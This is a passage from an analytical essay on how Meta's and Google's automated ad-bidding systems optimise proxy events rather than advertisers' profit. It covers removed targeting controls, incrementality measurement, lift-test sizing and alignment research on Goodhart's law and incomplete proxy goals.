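The interests of platforms and advertisers also differ over how much of the budget to spend. Yang and colleagues list the share of the budget spent as a platform metric. In one of their simulations, with 48 advertisers, a method called GAVE spent essentially all of the budgets, while another, BidFlow, spent 88%. A platform that cared only about money spent that day would have chosen GAVE, but BidFlow produced 7% more conversions, and only 25% of its advertisers exceeded their target cost, compared with 67% under GAVE.

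An advertiser can have the same problem within one campaign. Suppose the shop that keeps $60 from each sale gives the system a $3,000 budget, and that it would not have gained any of the customers in the table without the ads.

| Spending | Extra customers | Margin | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First $1,000 | 30 | $1,800 | $800 |
| Second $1,000 | 20 | $1,200 | $200 |
| Third $1,000 | 12 | $720 | a loss of $280 |

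The shop should stop at $2,000. Under the bid strategy that Meta recommends, "lowest cost without a cap", the system will try to spend all $3,000. The average cost per customer is then $48, which is below $60, so the campaign looks successful. It does make a profit of $720, but it would have made $1,000 with the smaller budget. Setting a target average cost of $50 wouldn't have helped, because $48 already meets it. The shop chose the budget itself and nobody deceived it, but the platform earns an extra $1,000 from the mistake.

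Platforms also have a reason to sell weak placements, since an unsold slot earns nothing. Cheap slots can be a bargain for advertisers too, but they are a bad deal when the counted event is easy to produce and worth little, as with accidental clicks in phone apps.

A platform may also have its own reasons for wanting advertisers to adopt its new tools. Gray (2026), in *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools*, quotes Susan Harangi of the Australian agency Edge Marketing, who said the rapid rollout "feels more aligned with Meta's broader AI adoption goals". According to Harangi, Meta turns on a number of its AI changes to ads by default and sometimes applies them to ads that were running before the feature existed. Her agency turns most of them off.

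Harangi's own test was more favourable to Meta. An ad with an AI-generated background brought in five purchases in a month, while the original brought in none. But the AI version also got twice the spending, so even if the two ads had been equally good, it would have had about a 13% chance of getting all five purchases. Harangi didn't draw a broad conclusion from the test.

### From exclusions to suggestions

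Over about three years, Meta has made many of its advertisers' instructions less binding. Meta's *Expanding the availability of Advantage detailed targeting* (2024) described a setting that lets the system show ads to people outside the group an advertiser selected if it predicts better performance. In 2025 Meta also began letting advertisers enter age and gender as suggestions. Meta (2025) told developers that ads with these suggestions will reach people who don't match them when that is likely to improve results.

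Meta went further with exclusions and removed some of them outright. Until January 2025, a roofing company could tell Meta not to show its ads to people with particular interests or jobs. *Removal of Detailed Targeting Exclusions* (Alston and Hakobyan, 2025) announced the end of this option. Existing campaigns kept their exclusions until someone edited them. Advertisers could still exclude a custom audience, such as a list of past customers, and people who worked for certain employers.

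That October, Meta loosened its placement exclusions. Crochat (2025), in *Introducing Limited Spend on Excluded Placements in Marketing API*, explained that up to 5% of an advertiser's spending could now go to each excluded placement when this was likely to improve performance. A company that excludes six placements could therefore have up to 30% of its spending go to them. Companies that buy ads through their own software have to request this feature. It is on by default for sales and leads campaigns set up through Meta's ordinary ad-buying page, and advertisers have to untick a box to turn it off, according to PPC Land's *Meta pushes spending 5% on excluded placements for sales and leads campaigns*.

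The change most relevant to purchases that would have happened anyway is the removal of the cap on the share of the budget spent on existing customers. Meta's older automated shopping campaigns let an advertiser set this cap, but *ASC and AAC deprecation MAPI V25.0* (Patel, 2026) confirmed that the new Advantage+ campaigns don't have it.

The cap could turn a loss into a profit. In the earlier example, the shop lost $1,000 by spending $4,000 on loyal customers. If it had capped spending on them at 20% of the budget and spent the rest on new prospects, the ads would have caused 10 purchases among loyal customers and 80 among prospects, for a profit of $1,400.

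Rijo's claim that the cap has no equivalent in the new structure is a little too strong, because Meta tells developers how to rebuild it by splitting a campaign in two. One part targets only a list of existing customers and has a spending limit, and the other excludes everyone on that list. The old cap was a single setting, whereas this method requires the advertiser to know that it is possible, keep the list up to date, and let the campaign go through the learning phase again.

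The latest change, a loss of control over where ads appear, is the least certain. On 25 August 2026 the marketer Bram Van der Hallen wrote that some advertisers were losing the option to choose placements at all, though he had not seen this in his own accounts. Social Media Today also reported that Meta was removing the option to exclude whole platforms, such as one of its apps. PPC Land's *Some Meta advertisers lose placement controls with bid cuts capped at 90%* (2026) notes that Meta had not announced a general removal and that its help pages still described manual selection.

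Where the option has gone, advertisers can lower their bids for a placement by at most 90%. If the language company bids £5 for a sign-up, it can go no lower than 50p. It would lose most auctions at that price, but it could still win slots that hardly anyone else wants, which are often the ones it was trying to avoid. Advertisers can still block publishers for a whole account, but an agency that runs several clients' ads through one account can't apply the block to just one of them.

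### What the performance figures measure

Meta defends these changes with cost figures. Each figure compares a setting Meta recommends with the alternative that gives the advertiser more control. The last column shows how much more the average conversion would have to be worth under the alternative to offset its higher cost.

| Recommended setting | Reported saving | Extra value needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
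| No detailed targeting exclusions | 22.6% (median cost per conversion) | 29% |
| Automatic placements | 11.7% (average cost per action) | 13% |
| Automated shopping campaigns | 12% (cost per purchase) | 14% |

Any competent optimiser should produce savings like these. Without an exclusion, the system can still choose the same people it would have chosen with one, so removing the exclusion should lower the cost of the counted event or leave it unchanged. But the advertiser may have added the exclusion because some of those cheap events were worthless. If the roofing company excluded job-seekers, its leads would cost more, but the exclusion would be worth keeping if the share of genuine homeowners among those leads rose by more than 29%.

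The figures don't measure the value of the conversions or how many of them the ads caused. They also come with little documentation. Alston and Hakobyan attribute the 22.6% to "an advertiser test" without saying how many campaigns it covered. PPC Land notes that Meta hasn't published the sample size or dates behind the 11.7%, or which placements the manual group had chosen. Advertisers would count as manual whether they excluded one placement or twenty.

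MediaPost's *Meta Further Consolidates Ad-Targeting Options* also mentions 5% more conversions on Instagram and 3% more on Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg credited these gains to a new recommendation model, so they don't measure the effect of taking controls away from advertisers.

The savings can still be real. Many exclusions are guesses, and a shop that excluded people over 60 may have been turning away good customers. If its purchases are all worth about the same, and the ads cause a similar share of them with or without the exclusion, a 22.6% saving is worth having. Ori Gold, who runs the agency Bench Media, told AdNews that Meta's tools for bidding, placement and audience expansion perform well when they have enough conversion data, and that his agency is using them more. He was warier of letting a platform "both deliver and grade its own automation", so his agency also checks broader business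 results and whether the ads caused additional sales.

### What advertisers have gained and lost sight of

Advertisers have also gained some information, including Google's channel reports and Meta's stricter count of clicks. In August 2026 Van der Hallen reported that advertisers could ask Meta AI about their campaigns, and that a new estimate would show how much a campaign was likely to spend per day at its target cost. The estimate is based on only two days of data from similar campaigns, so it may be unreliable for a shop that sells mostly at weekends.

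These additions mostly describe results, while the system now makes more of the decisions behind them. *Brainlabs warns Meta's AI creative could leave brands unsure what worked* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a column by Liz DeAngelis of the agency Brainlabs, who argues that advertisers also learn less as a result. An advertiser used to change one thing about an ad, such as its picture or opening line, and reuse what it learned in its next campaign or on another platform. If Meta keeps changing several things at once without a detailed record, the advertiser may see better results without knowing why. The column contains no data, and DeAngelis still recommends trying the tools on a small part of a campaign. Her concern is reasonable for a company that also advertises on television or TikTok, but it matters less to a shop that sells only through Meta and doesn't much care why an ad works.

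### What the Google search case found

In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in the US government's antitrust case against Google that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks to make it the default search engine. In his later decision on remedies, *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) repeats the finding that these agreements let Google raise the price of text ads "without any meaningful competitive constraint" and earn monopoly profits.

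This is much stronger evidence of a conflict of interest than a formula in a research paper. A platform whose advertisers have nowhere else to go can charge them more without losing them, so it has less reason to keep them happy. But the finding covers only text ads in general search, and the court did not find that Google had monopoly power over search advertising as a whole. It found the default agreements illegal, but did not rule that automated bidding was unlawful or that Performance Max worked against its users.

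Mehta ordered Google to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, partly to stop it from "increasing prices by secretly fine-tuning its ad auctions". The disclosures should help advertisers work out why a price has risen, but they won't show why a particular person saw their ad.

Mehta refused two other requests that would have given advertisers more control. The plaintiffs wanted Google to share detailed data on individual searches and to restore "exact match" bidding, which would let an advertiser bid on a search phrase without also bidding on phrases that Google considers similar. He refused because the plaintiffs had not shown that either change would increase competition in text ads. His refusal doesn't settle whether advertisers are worse off without exact match. A company could well waste money on loosely related searches even if restoring the option would not help Google's rivals.

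Advertisers keep some control over where their search ads appear. A Google witness testified that advertisers can opt any search or shopping campaign out of the partner websites that also carry Google's ads (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). That testimony doesn't establish that they can do the same for Performance Max campaigns.

### Dividing money between platforms

An advertiser that can't inspect any platform's software can still compare results across platforms and move its money between them. Deng and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, study how effective this can be.

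They proved that adjusting only the target returns can fail badly, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a platform can supply up to 10,000 sign-ups at £5 each, and the language company has £10,000. If the company sets a target cost but no budget, the system buys all 10,000 sign-ups for £50,000 when the target is £5 or more, and none when it is lower. The company can't afford £50,000, so it has to set a lower target and gets no sign-ups. With a budget of £10,000, it could have bought 2,000.

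Budgets work because the company can keep moving money until the last pound brings in the same number of conversions on every platform. If the total return is still too low, it can spend less overall. Deng and colleagues also give a method for finding the right budgets when the advertiser sees only each platform's total conversions and spending. The error shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/3}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds of adjustment, so halving it takes eight times as many rounds. A company that adjusts its budgets weekly would need 64 weeks to halve the error it had after 8, and prices and customers may have changed by then.

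The main results also assume that every platform honestly buys as many conversions as it can for the advertiser. In simulations, the method got worse only gradually as platforms bought less efficiently. But it would still send too much money to a platform that overstates its conversions.

### Telling bidding software the wrong value

Even when bidding software is accurate and serves only the advertiser, the advertiser might do better by giving it a false instruction. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2022) shows this in a model where each user tells a bidding agent what an item is worth, and the agents then compete in the same auction many times. Each agent learns by regret minimisation, so over time it does about as well as it would have with the best single bid. The agents have no interests of their own, yet in auctions where the winner pays the runner-up's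 bid, users can gain by misstating their values to them.

This happens because an agent that keeps losing earns nothing whether it bids slightly too little or far too little, so it stops learning anything useful. Its bids can then stay low, and the winner pays less than the ad slot is worth to the loser. Suppose a slot is worth £5 to company A and £4 to company B, and that a losing agent's bids end up spread evenly between zero and the value it was given. (The real spread would depend on the learning rule.) If both companies give their agents the true values, A wins and pays £2 on average, and B gets nothing. If B tells its agent that the slot is worth £10, B wins and pays £2.50 on average, gaining £1.50 each time. A could then exaggerate too, and the price could rise above what the slot is worth to either company.

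Kolumbus and Nisan find that advertisers always do best by reporting honestly to their bidding software in first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids. But when the instruction is a budget or a target cost per action, Alimohammadi and colleagues (2023) find that advertisers can gain by misreporting it in both first-price and second-price auctions.

An advertiser on Meta would find it hard to use either result. The models specify how the software learns or bids and how the auction sets prices, but Meta's bidding methods are mostly secret and change often. If the shop told the system that a sale is worth $90 instead of $60, it might win more customers cheaply, or it might end up paying $80 for each of them.

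## Ways of giving the system a better target

The shop can avoid that gamble by changing which event the system counts, or by reporting truthfully that some purchases are worth more than others. Either change can bring the system's target closer to profit. But events closer to profit tend to be rarer and to happen later, and chance affects them more.

Suppose the language company spends £1,000 on group B, the people who need a language for work. Fifty people sign up, and 38 of them finish three lessons within a week. After the month-long trial, 10 become customers, including 2 who would have subscribed without the ad.

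| Event | When the company knows | Number from £1,000 | Random error | Spending needed for a 14% error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-up | The same day | 50 | 14% | £1,000 |
| Finishing three lessons | After a week | 38 | 16% | £1,300 |
| Becoming a customer | After a month | 10 | 32% | £5,000 |
| Becoming an incremental customer | After a month, with a control group | 8 | 43% | £9,400 |

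The last row is the noisiest because the company has to subtract one uncertain count from another. It needs an equally large group that sees no ads, which here produces 2 customers. The difference between the groups is 8 customers, with a random error of $\sqrt{10+2}$, or about 3.5 customers, which is 43% of the difference.

In the experiment by Wernerfelt and colleagues, 63% of campaigns were not on course to reach the 50 purchases a week that Meta recommends. The researchers suggest that some advertisers don't know about the recommendation or overestimate their sales, while others believe that imperfect purchase optimisation is still better than the alternatives. That belief may be right, since the percentage loss from optimising for clicks was similar when the researchers included these smaller campaigns.

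### Uploaded sales and weighted sign-ups

The most direct remedy is to tell the platform which leads became customers. The language company could upload its sales and have the system count customers instead of sign-ups. If it has too few sales, it can keep counting sign-ups but report the expected value of each one, which is £3 for group A (people who like free trials) and £30 for group B.

A system that counts sign-ups ranks group A above group B, because £10,000 buys 2,000 sign-ups from group A and only 500 from group B. If the system counts their value instead, group A's sign-ups are worth £6,000 and group B's £15,000, so the ranking reverses. The values don't have to be exact. Group B ranks first whenever the company values a group B sign-up at more than four times a group A sign-up, so even a rough guess of £5 and £25 would have put the groups in the right order.

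Advertisers can give Google's system a better target by sending it lead scores or predictions of a customer's lifetime value. Google also advises them to bid for only one stage of a sale, because a campaign that counts both website visits and later sales can count the same customer twice.

Scores can fail badly when the system finds people who score well for the wrong reason. Suppose the company can't tell the groups apart, so it asks people on the sign-up form why they are learning and reports £30 for everyone who ticks "work". Some people tick the box out of curiosity. Their sign-ups cost £8 each, and only 2% of them become customers. By the reported values they return £3.75 per pound, compared with £1.50 for group B, so the system would spend the £10,000 on them. The report would show £37,500 of value, but the company would get 25 customers worth £3,750 in total. It would lose £6,250,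 compared with £4,000 when the system counted sign-ups. The company could correct the score once it saw how few of these people paid, but a month-long trial would delay the correction by a month.

A system that optimises for accurate purchase prices can still miss the advertiser's goal. Meta's *Building a suite of truth* (2025), a white paper on measuring ads, explains that the company's value optimisation treats two $100 purchases as worth more than four $20 ones. If a shop's profit margin is 10% on the expensive product and 60% on the cheap one, the two large purchases earn it $20 and the four small ones $48. Advertisers can solve this problem by sending Meta their profit instead of revenue. But a purchase the customer would have made anyway still counts in full, and if a shop's loyal customers place larger orders, weighting by value will send even more of the budget to them.

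Advertisers are adopting value optimisation quickly. Susan Li said on Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that annual spending through it was over $20 billion, more than twice the level of a year earlier and about 9% of Meta's advertising revenue. She didn't say how much it had added to advertisers' profits.

### Early signals that predict sales

An advertiser with few sales can also look for a more common event that predicts sales well. Dalessandro and colleagues studied banner campaigns and found that models trained on site visits identified buyers better than models trained on purchases.

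A surrogate index goes further and combines several early signals into one forecast of the later outcome. Gordon and colleagues mention a line of research that uses experiments to link short-term measures to long-term ones in this way. If $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are the early signals and $Y$ is the outcome the advertiser cares about, the index is the average outcome among past customers with the same signals:

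$$S = E[Y \mid s_1, \dots, s_k]$$

The language company could start with a single signal, the number of lessons people finish in their first week.

| Lessons finished | Share who become customers | Value to report | Share of group A | Share of group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1% | £1.50 | 85% | 5% |
| One or two | 5% | £7.50 | 13% | 19% |
| Three or more | 25% | £37.50 | 2% | 76% |

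These values still average £3 for group A and £30 for group B, but the company no longer needs to know who belongs to which group. It also learns much sooner which group is better. Spending £500 on each group produces too few customers to tell, but the company would also expect 2 people from group A and 19 from group B to finish three lessons. If the groups were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about once in 4,500 times.

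The index is reliable only if the ad affects sales through the signals in the index and those signals still predict sales as they did in the past. The company could break the second condition by shortening its lessons, since more people would then finish three without being more likely to pay. The delivery system could also break it by finding people who love free lessons but never buy. Adding more signals, such as entering card details, makes this less likely because a poor prospect would have to resemble a customer in several ways. The company also controls the index and can update it each month as sales come in.

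### Bidding on the effect of the ad

Uploaded sales and early signals don't show which customers bought because of the ad. Lewis and Wong's rule addresses this by basing the bid on the ad's effect, $\tau$, instead of the person's chance of buying. But $\tau$ is hard to learn because nobody can observe it for any one person.

Lewis and Wong therefore propose building experiments into the bidding. The software would randomise some of its bids, mainly where it is unsure what an ad is worth, and learn from the difference in sales. It has to be fast, because a bidder may face more than ten billion auctions a day and have less than 10 milliseconds for each. They also accept using an ordinary prediction model when it appears to agree with the experiments, because this can waste less money on exploration, though it introduces some bias.

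A cheaper approach is to correct one known flaw in the attribution rule. Diemert, Meynet and colleagues (2017), in *Attribution Modeling Increases Efficiency of Bidding in Display Advertising*, worked with data from the advertising company Criteo. Standard bidding software there tended to bid more for someone who had just clicked on an ad, although the platform would probably get the credit for any purchase without showing another one. The researchers multiplied the bid by

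$$1 - e^{-\lambda\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the time since the last click and $\lambda$ is a constant they estimated from past sales. The multiplier is zero just after a click and rises towards 1.

Diemert and colleagues then replayed a week of past auctions. The new bidder scored 12.32% higher than the standard one when they divided credit for sales using their own attribution model, but 14.15% lower when they gave all the credit to the last click. They point out that the last-click score favours a last-click bidder, but their own score favours their bidder in the same way. Neither score measures incremental sales. They also report positive results from live auctions, which are more convincing than a replay but still depend on the rule for crediting sales.

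### Predicting what an experiment would find

Gordon and colleagues, who found that last-click attribution estimates incremental conversions poorly, used the same 2,226 results from Meta experiments to develop a better estimate, called Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE). With each experiment as one training example, a model learns how a campaign's observable features relate to the incremental conversions per dollar measured in the experiment. It then predicts that number for campaigns that never had an experiment.

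Some features are settings, such as the budget and audience type. Others, such as the number of last-click conversions, become known only after the campaign. The table shows how well different sets of features predict the results of experiments the model did not train on.

| Information used | R-squared |
| --- | --- |
| Last-click conversions alone, with no model | 0.19 |
| Campaign settings | 0.35 |
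| Settings and total conversions | 0.46 |
| Settings, total conversions and last-click conversions | 0.85 |
| All features | 0.88 |

Last-click conversions are a poor measure of an ad's effect on their own, but they are the most useful input to a model that predicts it. They overstate the effect of ads far more in some industries than in others, and the model can learn to correct for this. For events late in the sales funnel, such as purchases, PIE disagrees with the experiment about 12% of the time on whether a campaign beat the median, compared with 19% for last-click attribution.

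PIE is less accurate on campaigns unlike those it was trained on. Its R-squared is 0.87 for new campaigns by advertisers in the training data but 0.72 for other advertisers. It falls from 0.81 to 0.60 when a model trained on experiments from 2019 predicts those from 2020, even though all the experiments took place between November 2019 and March 2020. The Christmas season may explain some of the drop, but a platform would still have to keep running new experiments.

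The results are weakest for the advertisers with the least data of their own. A model trained on medium and large advertisers had an R-squared of 0.30 for small ones, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on small advertisers. That estimate is uncertain because it is based on 55 results. Even those "small" advertisers had run tests with at least a million people and 5,000 conversions, so the language company is far outside the range of the data.

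A company could not easily build such a model for itself, either. The model's R-squared was 0.37 with 50 experiments and reached 0.72 with 400, a number that only a platform or a very large advertiser has. Gordon and colleagues suggest that platforms should continually run experiments in the background to fill gaps in the data. This would help small advertisers but leave the platform in charge of the measure.

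PIE predicts the effect of a whole campaign and doesn't identify which people to show the ad to. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2025) explains how Amazon extends a version of it to individual ads. In the paper's simplified example, the best predictor of a campaign's effect is 0.6 times the last-click credit plus 0.4 times the credit from a machine-learning model. Amazon then applies the same weights to each customer. An ad that gets full last-click credit and 0.7 from the model is credited with 0.6 + 0.28, or 0.88 of a conversion.

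This is a reasonable way to divide credit, but even if the weights are right for campaigns, they can be wrong for individual customers. If regular and new customers click on the same ad and the underlying models don't distinguish between them, the ad will get the same credit for both, though it may have had much more influence on whether the new customers bought.

### Meta's incremental attribution

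In 2025 Meta introduced an incremental attribution setting, which aims at incremental conversions by using models trained on past lift tests to decide who sees an ad. Gordon and colleagues write that its approach is similar to PIE's and that Meta developed it independently. Meta's white paper doesn't explain how the system gets from tests on large groups to a prediction for one person.

Meta reports in the white paper that the setting improved performance by 46% on average in 37 lift studies from July to October 2024. It counted only studies in which at least one version of the campaign had a statistically significant effect. That rule tends to select studies with unusually large results, though it doesn't obviously favour either setting. Meta also doesn't say how it calculated the average, which can change the result. If incremental attribution did twice as well in one study and half as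 well in another, the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 would suggest a 25% gain where there was none.

The white paper's main example is the make-up brand Laura Geller, which tried two versions of the new setting. With the better one, its incremental return on ad spend was 3.3 times higher.

Haus's *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) provides an outside check. Haus sells experiments to advertisers, so it benefits when they want to run tests, but it has no obvious stake in which setting performs better. It used a geometric mean, which avoids the averaging problem. In the table, a figure above 1 means that incremental attribution produced more incremental revenue per dollar than the standard setting.

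| Period of the tests | All brands (80% interval) | Brands that sell only direct to consumers | Brands that also sell through other channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2024 to June 2025 | 0.80 (0.58 to 1.10) | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.43) | 1.38 | 1.02 |

In the first period, which includes the months of Meta's 37 studies, Haus found no sign of a 46% gain. The setting seems to have improved by the second period. That period included more direct sellers, who benefit most, but this explains only part of the change. With an equal mix of the two types of brand in both periods, the figure would still have risen from about 0.85 to 1.19.

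The later result is close to Meta's own. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), Li said the latest version produced 24% more incremental conversions than standard attribution. Haus doesn't publish the number of tests, and for some it compared the new setting with earlier tests of the old one instead of running both at once. Still, two separate sources report a gain of about a quarter, which is good evidence that the setting works for many direct sellers.

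Targeting incremental conversions still leaves a gap between proxy and goal. The system maximises the conversions that a model predicts are incremental, so it will tend to spend too much where the model overestimates them. Incremental conversions can also be worthless. Most people in group A would never have tried the language company's lessons without the ad, so nearly all their sign-ups are incremental, but only 2% of those who sign up ever pay. The company would also need to choose a better conversion event.

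Advertisers also can't verify the reported number from their own records. Seer Interactive's *We Tested Meta's New Incremental Attribution setting on $1M in Ad Spend* looked at six accounts in April 2025. Meta classed 87% of their conversions as incremental, whereas the agency put the share at 67% using Google Analytics. The agency's estimate had no control group, so the gap doesn't show that Meta was wrong. Meta runs the lift tests, trains the model and reports the result, and only a separate experiment could show whether its figure is right.

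### How large an experiment has to be

A small advertiser may not have the resources to run that experiment. Wernerfelt and colleagues cite work by the economists Randall Lewis and Justin Rao on how hard it is to measure the effect of ads precisely. Showing an ad to one person costs very little, so even a tiny effect can make it profitable, but tiny effects are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in what people buy.

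Consider the shop that keeps $60 from each sale and pays $0.40 to advertise to each person. It breaks even if the ad raises a person's chance of buying by 0.40/60, or 0.67 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two equal groups needs about

$$N = 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)}{d^2}$$

people, where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the chances of buying with and without the ad. (The 7.84 is $(1.96 + 0.84)^2$, which comes from the chosen significance level and the 80% chance.) Because $d$ is squared, detecting half the difference takes four times as many people.

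| | Loyal customers | New prospects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the ad | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| Distance from breaking even | 0.17 points | 0.33 points |
| People per group to show that the ad has an effect | 58,000 | 2,300 |
| People per group to show whether it makes money | 520,000 | 21,000 |

The shop has only 10,000 prospects and 10,000 loyal customers. That is enough to show that the ad works on prospects, but not that it is profitable. To prove that advertising to loyal customers loses money, the shop would have to spend $208,000 on ads, 52 times the cost of the campaign it wants to judge.

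Withholding the ad from a control group of 21,000 prospects would cost the shop $4,200 in profit. Lewis and colleagues reject putting half of all customers in control groups because it would cut advertisers off from much of the audience they want.

Large advertisers can detect the effect of their ads much more easily. Haus' *Is Meta Incremental?* reports that 96% of tests covering a company's whole Meta account had detected a significant effect by the halfway point. But these tests only show whether all of a company's Meta ads together have any effect. Finding out whether one campaign makes money, or which of two settings is better, takes far more data.

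The platforms have made experiments more accessible. In May 2025 Google lowered its minimum budget for them to $5,000, according to PPC Land's *Meta's suite of truth framework rewrites how advertisers measure ad impact* (2026). At the shop's prices, that would pay for ads to 12,500 people, enough to detect an effect on prospects but not to establish a profit. Google has also said it will let advertisers choose the level of statistical confidence. A lower level produces answers sooner, but at 80% confidence one in five tests of a useless ad will appear to find an effect, compared with one in twenty at 95%.

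### Turning test results into instructions

A lift test produces one number for a whole group, weeks after the auctions, so the system can't use it directly to choose whom to bid for next. But the advertiser can use the result to set values. Meta describes adjusting bids to the expected incremental value of each audience. If tests showed that ads caused 50 of 1,050 purchases by loyal customers and 100 of 200 by prospects, the shop could value a loyal customer's purchase at $2.86 (50/1,050 of $60) and a prospect's at $30. A loyal customer's purchase costs $3.81 and a prospect's costs $20, so a system that used these values would choose the prospects.

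The correction holds only while the mix of people within each group stays the same. A system credited with $30 for any prospect's purchase will target the prospects most likely to buy, who may also be the most likely to buy without the ad. The shop would have to repeat the tests to notice the change.

Using a correction factor from someone else's experiments would also be risky. In the experiments behind PIE, last-click attribution credited Meta's ads with too many conversions, and correcting the count would have meant multiplying it by about 0.75 on average. Meta's white paper, which uses 307 later studies by 54 advertisers, reports that the advertisers' attribution models gave Meta too little credit, and recommends multiplying by at least 1.45. Both can be right, because the studies cover different years and compare different counts. But a company that applied the wrong factor would misjudge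 its ads' effect by a factor of almost two.

Experiments can also show an advertiser where extra spending has become less effective. The food company Huel had been aiming its Meta ads at people likely to buy. Lift tests showed diminishing returns in its older markets, so it tried campaigns that reached as many people as possible in new audiences. Meta says the return on additional spending rose sixfold, though it chose to publish this case and gives few details. The white paper also says that businesses running 15 or more experiments a year get 30% better ad performance than those running none. This is weak evidence that experiments improve performance, because companies that can afford so many probably differ in other ways.

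### Regional tests

A company can also turn off its ads in some regions and compare total sales there with sales in other regions, as eBay did. This captures purchases the platform has no data on, such as those in shops or on Amazon. Haus found that for brands that do at least a quarter of their business outside their own websites and apps, about 32% of the measurable effect of Meta's ads was on sales made elsewhere. This could be one reason incremental attribution has helped such brands less, if Meta's models learn mostly from the online sales that advertisers report.

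Regional tests give the advertiser the most control over the result, because it can count the sales in its own accounts. But a country has few regions, and their sales vary for many other reasons, so a small effect is even harder to detect than in a test that randomises people. Some customers also see an ad in one region and buy in another.

The advertiser still relies on the platform to keep ads out of the regions the advertiser has chosen. Liftlab, which sells measurement software, warns that Meta has changed its geographic definitions, and that a regional test designed on the previous year's definitions may no longer use the regions the advertiser intended.

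## What the case shows about delegating goals to optimisers

Regional tests, sales uploads and early signals are all ways of coping with the gap between the event a system counts and the advertiser's real goal. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to get AI systems to do what people intend, have analysed the same gap more generally. Some of their definitions and theorems fit advertising better than others.

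### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law.

In the regressional kind, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest scores also selects for luck. Suppose a shop runs 20 equally good ads that each bring in five purchases a week on average. The top ad will typically get nine or ten in its first week by chance, then fall back to about five. Delivery systems have this problem in the learning period, when early luck can decide which groups see an ad. The harm is usually small, because the lucky ad is no worse than the others and more data shrinks the error.

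The language company had a more serious problem, because its cheap sign-ups were systematically worse than its expensive ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's nearest category is an "ignored additional cause". People sign up partly because they want to learn a language and partly because they like free trials. This is a worse case of regressional failure if the extra cause behaves like ordinary noise; otherwise, they class it as extremal.

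Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes a proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the Spanish survey campaigns, 41% of the people who clicked finished the survey when Meta maximised completions, but only 0.6% did when it maximised clicks. Using the first figure to predict the second would have given an overestimate by a factor of more than 60. The example doesn't quite fit the definition, because Manheim and Garrabrant mean a relationship observed before optimisation, and the researchers ran no campaign without optimisation.

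Causal failure requires somebody to intervene. eBay saw that people who clicked on its search ads went on to buy, so it paid for more ads. The ads brought more paid clicks but hardly any extra sales, since many of those people had already decided to buy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this "metric manipulation", though eBay's marketers weren't trying to fool anyone. A delivery system that seeks out people who are about to buy selects them without changing what they do, and Manheim and Garrabrant count selection based on a misread cause as regressional or extremal. So only the decision to pay for the ads fits the causal category well, even though purchases that would have happened anyway seem like the obvious example of mistaking correlation for cause.

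Adversarial failure comes from other people pursuing their own goals. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. The drug survey that paid $20 and had 93% of its responses rejected fits this closely. Ad networks were also responding to a reward when they claimed credit for Uber installs, but they selected installs that were about to happen instead of producing them. The delivery system fits this category badly because it has no competing goal of its own, although the company that runs it does. The system may still amplify fraud by learning from fake forms.

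The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A larger sample reduces noise but only gives a more precise count of fake forms. A control group shows how many purchases would have happened anyway, but it wouldn't have helped the language company much, since its ads caused most of the worthless sign-ups.

### Goals that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when a goal omits something its owner values. A person's utility $U(s)$ in a state of the world $s$ rises with each of that state's $L$ attributes. The attributes compete for limited resources, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where $C$ also rises with each attribute. The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the robot maximises it.

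Their main theorem concerns the set of states that are both possible and reasonably good:

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

Suppose this set is compact for every $u$, which loosely means that going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Then a robot optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This guarantee provably fails if the set isn't compact for some $u$. Roughly speaking, diminishing returns make the condition hold, because each further gain in the proxy is worth less than what the robot gives up for it.

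Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system maximises only the first two. In the table, the starting values are invented and no attribute can go below zero.

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Proxy | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
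| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The optimisation helps at first and then more than cancels its own gains, while the proxy rises throughout.

Ad systems meet some of the theorem's conditions. The counted event omits things the advertiser values, and a pound spent on people who like free trials can't be spent on people who need a language for work. Returns also diminish as a campaign runs out of cheap results.

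But the omitted attributes can't fall very far. A campaign can't win fewer than zero customers, and an advertiser can't normally lose much more than its budget and the cost of chasing bad leads. So the result that utility becomes arbitrarily low doesn't apply to an ordinary advertiser's profit, though a lawsuit over a discriminatory job ad could cost more than the campaign did.

Optimising for the proxy also tends to achieve part of the goal. In the model, the robot can freely trade one attribute for another, but here every student has to sign up before paying. Even Meta's click-optimised ads brought in about three-quarters as many extra customers as its purchase-optimised ones.

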